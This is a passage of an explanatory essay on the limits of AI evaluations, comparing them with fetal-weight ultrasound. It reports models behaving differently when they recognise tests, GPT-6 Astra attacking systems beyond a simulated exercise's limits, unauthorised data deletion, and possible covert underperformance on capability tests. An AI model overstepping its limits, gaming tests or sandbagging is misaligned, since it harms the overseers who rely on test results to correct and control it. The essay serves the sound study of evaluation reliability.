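The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses. The method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Everyone involved in forecasting, grading the replies or counting the outcomes worked for OpenAI, which made the models.

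### What outsiders can do

Outside researchers cannot repeat the study because the conversations are private. They can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting others publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with the company's private data.

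The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of about 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.4 with public WildChat data and 1.75 with recent private conversations. With the public data, errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents and tools, work that people rarely gave a chatbot in 2023, than for the rest.

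Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Anthropic's automated alignment test, Petri, had ranked 11 of the same models, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Sheahan and Carroll could not check either ranking against real use, because the companies do not share their private data with each other. They suggest that both methods may mostly detect common failings rather than the serious ones Petri was built to find.

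Researchers can check forecasts of benchmark scores without private data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts the scores of new models from those of older ones. The median error in its forecasts of GPT-4.1's other scores was 7.3 points when one score was known and 2.4 points when ten were known. Such forecasts could save a lot of testing, but they predict one proxy for behaviour after release from another.

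### When the model can tell that it is a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Ultrasound estimates of fetal weight don't have this problem, because measuring a fetus doesn't change its weight.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They gave the model finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about how others would grade or monitor it.

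| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating for a better score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
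| AIME (a mathematics exam) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The model seems to have recognised tests mainly from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and knowing that a mathematics problem is from an exam does not make it easier to solve. Awareness matters more in tests of honesty or obedience, where a model can do well just by behaving better than it usually would. In those tests, graders also judged more often that awareness had affected the model's decisions.

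The simulated conversations looked almost exactly like real ones to GPT-5.2, which is one of the method's main advantages, but that advantage may be shrinking. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. The last comparison is imperfect because several models produced the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags in the simulation for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, while Sol received 73. To check whether awareness could explain the difference, OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed it, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags.

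That check catches only awareness that the model writes down. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found written awareness in 41 to 51 percent of its samples from Astra, depending on how long it let the model reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse. Britain's AISI saw Astra attack systems outside the limits of a simulated security exercise, and the model often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before overstepping their limits.

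A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability. Transformer reported that OpenAI has said it would probably not catch Astra doing so covertly.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI piloted these estimates with the release of GPT-5.4 and has continued to publish them, but it has not checked them all against real use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, April 2026) forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break the company's rules on harassment, and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. Three months later, when GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI said it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use because it had changed the simulation too much. It promised to prioritize such comparisons.

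The new harassment forecast, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the new method, so most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 probably comes from changes in the measurement. Improving the method is reasonable, but to check a forecast, a developer has to keep the old version running long enough to count the outcome. Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with the new version gave median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as deception. This shows how realistic the simulation is but does not test a forecast.

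In a later forecast, the simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent for OpenAI's staff, would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of its work inside the company found an increase of similar size. OpenAI gives no figures for the match in its text. This was also not purely a forecast, because some of the replayed conversations came from staff already using a near-final version of the model.

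### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a developer that checked every forecast would see only some of the outcomes (selective observation). If it holds a model back or retrains it because it forecasts bad behaviour, the original model never reaches users, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

Suppose eight candidate models would all misbehave at a rate of 40 per 100,000 after release. The simulation predicts 20 for four of them and 80 for the other four, so it is wrong by a factor of two in each direction. The developer releases the four with low predictions and retrains the rest. Each released model then misbehaves at twice the predicted rate. Anyone reading the record would conclude that the simulation always underestimates, because the four models it overestimated were never released and their predictions were never checked.

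Safeguards also make it harder to check forecasts against behaviour after release. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 covered the model alone, and the company expected lower rates of bad replies in practice because other systems would catch some of them. Tests before release put Astra at OpenAI's highest level of cyberattack capability, so the company strengthened its protections. Real use will therefore show only how Astra behaves with those protections in place.

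Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses a related problem at companies that change their AI products often. Such a company might release changes with very good test scores without further checks, drop those with very bad scores, and run experiments on real users only for those in between. It then learns outcomes only for the middle group, so if high scores stop predicting better results for users, the experiments may not show it.

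Schultzberg would fix this by picking some of the clear cases at random and running the experiment anyway. He also shows why a company might not want to skip experiments. Across 183 changes tested by the media site Upworthy, test scores were only weakly related to the effect on users, even though both had been measured precisely. Under his example rule, every change would go to an experiment.

Random checks are practical for a new prompt or a different ranking of search results, but not for a model that might help with a serious attack. For milder misbehaviour, a developer can recover some of the missing outcomes by keeping and grading the replies that its safeguards blocked. This would show what the model wrote, but not what users would have asked next if they had received those replies.

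## Why are tests least reliable for the strongest systems and the rarest failures?

An estimate is least reliable where it is based on few cases. Hadlock's formula, for example, was probably derived from only a handful of babies above 4,500 g. Similarly, AI evaluators run out of tasks hard enough to challenge models as the models improve, and a test of practical size may not contain a single instance of a rare failure.

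### From human hours to a time horizon

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task at which an agent has a 50% chance of success according to a fitted curve. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need, so the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. An agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

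p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80 percent chance of success.

Suppose a test has ten tasks, two each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the agent tries each one once. Let β be 1, so the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The best-fitting h is then the value that makes the predicted number of successes equal the actual number.

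| Tasks solved | Time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 21.0 |
| 9 | 51.5 |
| 10 | No finite value |

An agent that solves every task of up to 4 hours and one of the 8-hour tasks has an estimated horizon of about 11 hours. If it also solves both 16-hour tasks, the estimate more than quadruples, to over 51 hours.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's suite has many more than ten tasks, but few of them are long. The version that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. None of the 228 was longer than 30 hours.

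The first four rows below come from that release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written five weeks later. In between, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
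| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

The bottom of the interval stays at roughly half the estimate throughout. For Opus 4.6, the top is far above the estimate because the tasks could barely measure how good the model was beyond showing that it was good. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, the interval for a single model already contained that whole range.

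In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing test suite.

Adding more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But such tasks are expensive to make, and somebody has to spend days on each one to time it.

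METR updated its measurements again in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is longer than any task in the January suite.

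In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This shows that the models are weak at such work, but a task can't show which model is best if they all score zero or all solve it.

### Choices that raise or lower the estimate

The method of analysis matters more when data are scarce. In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depended on its own choices, mainly using Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was then 11 hours 59 minutes. In November *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times.

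| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models |
| Allow for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Count people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher |
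| Use the ordinary average of human times | Up to about 25% higher |

The fitted curve can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR recalculated as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent success at a longer task length. The same change almost doubled the 80 percent horizon, to over two hours.

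One remedy is to give all models the same slope. METR found that a shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each model. With the shared slope, the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours.

Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks from one set, RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the model scored highly on them because it is good at tasks that involve optimising programs. If so, the 12-hour figure depends heavily on how many such tasks were in the suite.

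Errors in the task lengths mostly raise the top estimates. METR calculates that 80 percent of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be shorter than listed, for the same reason that babies with very high weight estimates tend to weigh less than estimated. METR's estimate of a 30 percent reduction is rough, and METR could not rule out any value from zero to 60 percent.

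Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If one person finishes a task in 3 hours and another gives up after 10, the published length is 3 hours, though the task is probably harder than that. METR agrees that counting failures would increase the published lengths, but left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The published lengths are probably too long in another way, because the people METR paid knew the projects less well than an employee would and were slower than top engineers would have been.

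Most of these changes leave the estimate inside its published interval. METR considers the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of the first suite. Only six tasks in that suite took between 2 and 4 hours, and most of them were security contests, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on security contests.

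### Is the trend safer than the points?

METR's main reply to such criticism is that the rate of improvement matters more than any one model's horizon. Its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so a twofold error at one end changes the slope by less than 8 percent. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

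The defence is weaker for recent changes in the speed of progress. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the new tasks seem to differ somewhat in difficulty. METR also acknowledges that if it has misjudged the longest tasks, few of which have measured human times, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that the public data can't confirm or rule out.

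Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. They allow the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to curve, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their curves predicted unseen results better than METR's on all 12 measures they used. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly increased with human time. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

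That flat stretch affects older models, but nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it is flat there too, a slightly better model could seem to jump from week-long tasks to month-long ones, while a steep curve could make real progress look like a stall. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend so far. When they ignored human time and plotted their estimates of the models' underlying ability, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart.

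Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with the length of tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

A gap of that size does not contradict METR's measurements. METR limits its claims to self-contained software tasks that a program can mark, and warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. It has also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Naam lists another objection, that some real requests may be impossible to fulfil. If 15 percent were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. But Naam's comparison is still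 a good reason not to use a horizon measured on METR's suite to forecast how AI will do at ordinary work.

### Hidden differences and exaggerated winners

Most benchmarks report a percentage rather than a time horizon, and a percentage cannot rise above 100. When the best systems solve nearly every task, their scores are too close to show which is better, a problem called a ceiling effect.

Suppose model B always has twice model A's odds of solving a task. On tasks that A solves half the time, B solves 67 percent, a gap of 17 points. On easy tasks that A solves 95 percent of the time, B solves 97.4 percent, a gap of 2.4 points. B's advantage in odds is the same, but an evaluator would need about seven times as many easy tasks to detect it equally well.

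A time horizon stretches the differences instead of squeezing them. In the ten-task example, solving a ninth task added 30 hours. The same lack of hard tasks then produces a very wide interval, so readers can at least see that the estimate is uncertain.

Ceiling effects make strong systems look too similar, and choosing the system with the highest score tends to overstate how good that system is. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 70, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or about 4.6 points, so the top model will score about 74.6. It is no better than the others, and on a fresh test it would average 70.

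The effect remains when the models really differ. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer's test score will be about 6.5 points above the group's average, but its true score will be only 3.3 points above. The highest true score among the ten will be 4.6 points above the average, so the top scorer is often not the best model.

A developer who tries ten versions of a model or ten prompts and publishes the best score makes the same error. This is also why the Calgary doctors who selected women with high fetal weight estimates found that the babies were lighter than expected. The developer can avoid the error by choosing the version or prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its performance on another.

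Only errors that differ between models cause this problem. If a task is unusually easy for AI, every model gains and the ranking hardly changes. METR notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual horizons, but it still says there is little sense in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best. Luck also matters more near a ceiling, because the true differences shrink faster than the random errors.

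### What a clean test can exclude

The opposite problem arises when evaluators look for a failure and never see one. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would pass that test 37 percent of the time. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. Even then, a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day.

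The rule also applies in obstetrics. None of the 2,884 babies in the Big Baby trial broke a collarbone or an upper arm, but the true fracture rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

METR says it does not publish 99 percent time horizons because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. That number fits the rule of three, since 3/300 is 1 percent. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1 percent. If 2 percent were impossible to pass, every model would seem to fall short of 99 percent reliability at any length.

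The trials also have to be independent, but repeated attempts at the same task often are not. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent they would expect from independent attempts. A safety test of 1,000 trials might consist of 50 prompts with 20 attempts at each. If the attempts at each prompt always agree, the test provides only as much information as 50 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

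If the grader detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Developers cannot run billions of trials before release, and OpenAI's simulated conversations cannot measure very rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each trial.

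A language model's reply is partly random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on another attempt. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each request would produce the harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording one success or failure. Requests that the model refuses in every test can still have very different chances of success, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

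They then looked at how the worst request in a sample gets worse as the sample grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, suggests a pattern for many distributions. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every request in a small test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
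4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as the top one in 100,000.

On this line, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the worst request's probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The exponent goes from −6 to −5, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 5/6.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance that the worst request succeeds |
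|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.67 | 1 in 47 |

A small error in the measured part grows as the forecast extends to more requests. If the exponent at 1,000 requests had been 5.2 instead of 5, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been 1 in 8,000, and the forecast for a billion about 1 in 160.

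The combined risk from many requests matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, and found that it could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a harmful reply.

Their main experiments used AI-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested several Claude models, mostly by calculating the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many replies. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

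The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they did so 86 percent of the time. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also made the more dangerous mistake, underestimating the risk, more often. It did so 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

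A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted any reply that contained a key word from the instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75 percent of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method again did better than the bell curve, but its advantage was smaller on questions where the model had never favoured the harmful answer in the small test, which are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

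These results show that the method can extrapolate from hundreds of requests to tens of thousands. Jones and colleagues expect it to work for much larger numbers, but they could not check this because it would have required generating millions or billions of requests. The forecasts also had no margins of error, and they depend on which ten requests happened to score highest.

The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test. But attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a better model. Developers can instead search directly for prompts that break a model, which does not require a representative sample. Jones and colleagues point out, however, that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice and may miss others by searching among the wrong prompts.

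Extrapolation also assumes that the rarest failures follow the same pattern as the more common ones. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time, and no other request resembles it. A test of 1,000 requests would miss the trick 98 percent of the time, and a line fitted to the other requests would not predict it. Among 100,000 requests after release, the trick would appear about twice.

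## How should a decision allow for the error in the measurement?

A doctor who reads an estimate of 4,500 g can allow for its error by working out how likely the baby is to be that heavy and how much harm each possible mistake would do. Obstetricians have published most of the numbers needed for this calculation, but AI developers set similar thresholds with few of the equivalent numbers.

### The same scan result at different base rates

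*Accuracy of ultrasound biometry in the prediction of macrosomia* (Coomarasamy, Connock and colleagues, 2005) pooled studies of 19,117 women. The likelihood ratio for a birth weight above 4,000 g was 5.7 (interval 4.3 to 7.6) when Hadlock's method gave an estimate above 4,000 g, and 0.48 when the estimate was lower.

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, so the answer also depends on the base rate, the share of babies who are that heavy. If the base rate is 10 percent, the odds before the scan are 1 to 9, or 0.111. A positive scan raises them to 0.111 × 5.7, or 0.633, which is a probability of 0.633 / 1.633, or 39 percent. A negative scan lowers the odds to 0.053 and the probability to 5 percent.

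| Share of babies above 4,000 g | Chance after a positive scan | Chance after a negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 1% |
| 5.4% (Brazil, 2020) | 25% | 3% |
| 8% (United States, 2020) | 33% | 4% |
| 10% | 39% | 5% |
| 30% | 71% | 17% |

The two national rates come from *Prevalence of macrosomic newborn and maternal and neonatal complications*. Where 2 percent of babies are large, scanning 1,000 women correctly flags about 11 large babies and wrongly flags about 98 others. Nine out of ten positive scans are therefore false alarms, although the scan is no worse than before.

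The table also helps explain why two sources appear to disagree. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) advises in *Macrosomia* (2019) that ultrasound is most useful for ruling out a very heavy baby, while Coomarasamy and colleagues concluded that a positive result is more informative than a negative one. A negative scan only about halves the odds of a large baby, so the chance is low afterwards mainly because it was low before. In a group where 30 percent of babies are large, one in six of those with a negative scan would be large.

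The last row probably overstates how reliable a positive scan is, because it was calculated as if the likelihood ratio were the same in every group. In the West Midlands, the ratio was about 7.5 in the whole cohort but only about 2.1 among women whose baby was already suspected of being large.

### How many operations prevent one injury?

In 1996 Rouse and colleagues published a decision analysis in JAMA on whether doctors should offer a caesarean to every woman with a high estimate. They compared three policies: ordinary care without ultrasound, a planned caesarean for any estimate of at least 4,000 g, and a planned caesarean for any estimate of at least 4,500 g. They wanted to prevent permanent injury to the nerves of the baby's arm. *Cesarean Delivery for Fetal Macrosomia* (Gabbe, 1997) lists their inputs and results.

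| Policy | Caesareans per permanent injury prevented, no diabetes | The same, with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean from 4,000 g | 2,345 ($4.9 million) | 489 ($880,000) |
| Caesarean from 4,500 g | 3,695 ($8.7 million) | 443 ($930,000) |

The rarity of the injury explains much of this. For a baby of 4,500 g or more whose mother has no diabetes, Rouse and colleagues assumed a 14.5 percent risk of shoulder dystocia. They assumed that 26 percent of those cases injure the nerves and that 6.7 percent of those injuries are permanent. Multiplying these gives a risk of permanent injury of about 1 in 400. So even if doctors knew every baby's exact weight, they would have to do about 400 caesareans to prevent one permanent injury. If the mother has diabetes, the risk of shoulder dystocia at that weight rises to 52 percent, and the number of caesareans falls to about 110.

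Scan errors raise the number of caesareans per injury prevented about ninefold, from 400 to 3,695. Rouse and colleagues assumed that ultrasound finds 60 percent of large babies and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, which is close to what the likelihood ratios of Coomarasamy and colleagues imply. Rouse and colleagues also assumed that 1.5 percent of babies weigh 4,500 g or more when the mother has no diabetes. Among a million such women, the scans would correctly flag 9,000 babies and wrongly flag 98,500.

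This also explains why the higher threshold looks worse than the lower one for women without diabetes, which is odd at first sight. The babies above it are in more danger, but there are far fewer of them, and the assumed rate of false alarms stays at 10 percent. In practice a scan seldom gives an estimate as high as 4,500 g. *Macrosomia Delivery Planning* (2019) cites a specificity of 99 percent, meaning false alarms for only 1 percent of the other babies, and a sensitivity of 22 to 44 percent. (It gives these figures for women with diabetes, but the predictive values beside them imply a base rate of about 2 percent, which fits women without it better.)

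With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a third of the large babies found, the other inputs of Rouse and colleagues give roughly 800 to 1,500 caesareans per injury prevented, depending on how many of the wrongly flagged babies weigh over 4,000 g. Three years after the first analysis, *Prophylactic cesarean delivery for fetal macrosomia diagnosed by means of ultrasonography* (Rouse and Owen, 1999) still put the number above 1,000 for either threshold under the most plausible assumptions. The figure of 3,695 is therefore sensitive to the assumed accuracy of ultrasound, but the conclusion for women without diabetes seems fairly robust.

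Rouse and colleagues tested their result by varying the inputs. In one variation, they assumed that as many as 32 percent of nerve injuries were permanent. By simple proportion, that would reduce the number of caesareans needed to prevent one permanent injury from 3,695 to about 770. They still thought the cost was excessive. Gabbe objected that the analysis left out the cost of lawsuits and much of what a doctor knows about the individual woman. He continued to consider a caesarean for women with diabetes when the estimated fetal weight was 4,250 g or more.

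### Why the thresholds are so high

*Macrosomia Delivery Planning* gives ACOG's three grades of risk. Complications become more common from a birth weight of 4,000 g and more common still from 4,500 g, and the risk of stillbirth and death after birth also rises from 5,000 g. But ACOG, like CRICO, sets the threshold for considering a planned caesarean at 5,000 g, or 4,500 g with diabetes. For women without diabetes, that is 1,000 g above the weight at which the risk begins to rise.

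*Obstetric Care Consensus No. 1*, which ACOG published in 2014 with the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, bases the two thresholds on the number needed to treat (the number of operations needed to prevent one bad outcome) and cites Rouse and colleagues. Their analysis gave a reason to reject thresholds of 4,000 and 4,500 g for women without diabetes, but it did not include a 5,000 g policy, so the choice of 5,000 g was a judgment.

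The logic can be written as a rule. Suppose that an intervention does harm C to everyone who has it and prevents a harm H that would otherwise happen with probability p. It is worth doing when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Someone who would accept 443 caesareans to prevent one permanent injury, but not 2,345, is on the face of it treating the injury as between 443 and 2,345 times as bad as a caesarean. Few obstetricians would put it that way, but any threshold implies such a ratio.

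For women with diabetes, the analysis gives similar results for the two policies, 489 and 443 caesareans, so it is not surprising that professional bodies disagree. According to the review *Gestational Diabetes*, the international federation FIGO recommends a caesarean from 4,000 g, while ACOG and the Danish society recommend one from 4,500 g. The review calls such recommendations largely empirical because there are no high-quality studies to guide them. *Elective induction versus expectant management for suspected large-for-gestational-age fetuses* notes that Britain's NICE sets no weight and recommends that doctors discuss the options with each woman.

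A low threshold can do harm even when it triggers only a conversation. One hospital discussed the risks of shoulder dystocia and caesarean with every woman whose baby was estimated to weigh at least 4,000 g. *Counseling for fetal macrosomia* (2014) compared 238 babies over 4,000 g that the scan had correctly flagged with 205 that it had missed. In the flagged group, 48 percent of the women had a caesarean, against 9 percent in the missed group, and the rate of shoulder dystocia did not differ. The flagged babies were probably heavier, so the conversation may not explain the whole gap. If it does, it led to about 92 extra caesareans. At the risk that Rouse and colleagues assumed for babies of 4,000 to 4,499 g, those operations would have prevented, on average, less than 0.1 permanent injuries.

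A threshold also cannot protect babies below it. RCOG's *Shoulder Dystocia* (2012), the guideline of the British college of obstetricians, reports that conventional risk factors predicted only 16 percent of the cases that harmed the baby. It recommends that all maternity staff practise handling shoulder dystocia at least once a year, which helps whether or not anyone predicted the problem.

### Margins in the other direction

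AI developers also write thresholds into their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

The rule p > C / H also applies to AI tests, but the consequences of error are different. A false alarm means that a developer adds unneeded safeguards to a model, which costs money, may delay the release and blocks some legitimate requests. A miss could contribute to many deaths. If a developer thinks a miss would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should add the safeguards as soon as the chance that they are needed exceeds 1 in 1,000. Obstetricians put the threshold for surgery above the point where risk begins because most of the women they operated on would gain nothing.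 The same reasoning puts the trigger for dangerous capabilities below the level of concern, and the distance between the two is the safety margin.

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a true score of 80 and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. To catch 95 percent of models that are exactly at the dangerous level, the developer has to act on any measured score above about 72 (80 − 1.64 × 5). If users or developers might add another 6 points to the model's ability before the next test, the threshold has to drop to about 66. A harmless model with a true score of 70 would then exceed it 80 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without the allowance for later gains.

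A developer can only make this calculation if it knows the size of the error. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, allowed release with ordinary safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which describes the margin without giving it as a number. The margin needed depends on the error of the test, which can be very large for the strongest models. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval that reached 66 hours. A threshold of 40 hours would have been more than three times the estimate and still inside the interval.

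### Tests that can only rule out

Because missing a dangerous capability can do so much harm, evaluators often use tests meant to rule one out. They choose tasks that any dangerous model should manage, such as answering the questions a laboratory worker would face early in a project. A model that fails these tasks after a serious effort to draw out its abilities probably can't do the harder work that would make it dangerous. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because many harmless models pass too.

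If 95 percent of dangerous models and 40 percent of harmless ones would pass such a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.4, or 2.4, and a fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.6, or 0.083.

| Chance that the model is dangerous, before the test | After a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 8% | 70% |

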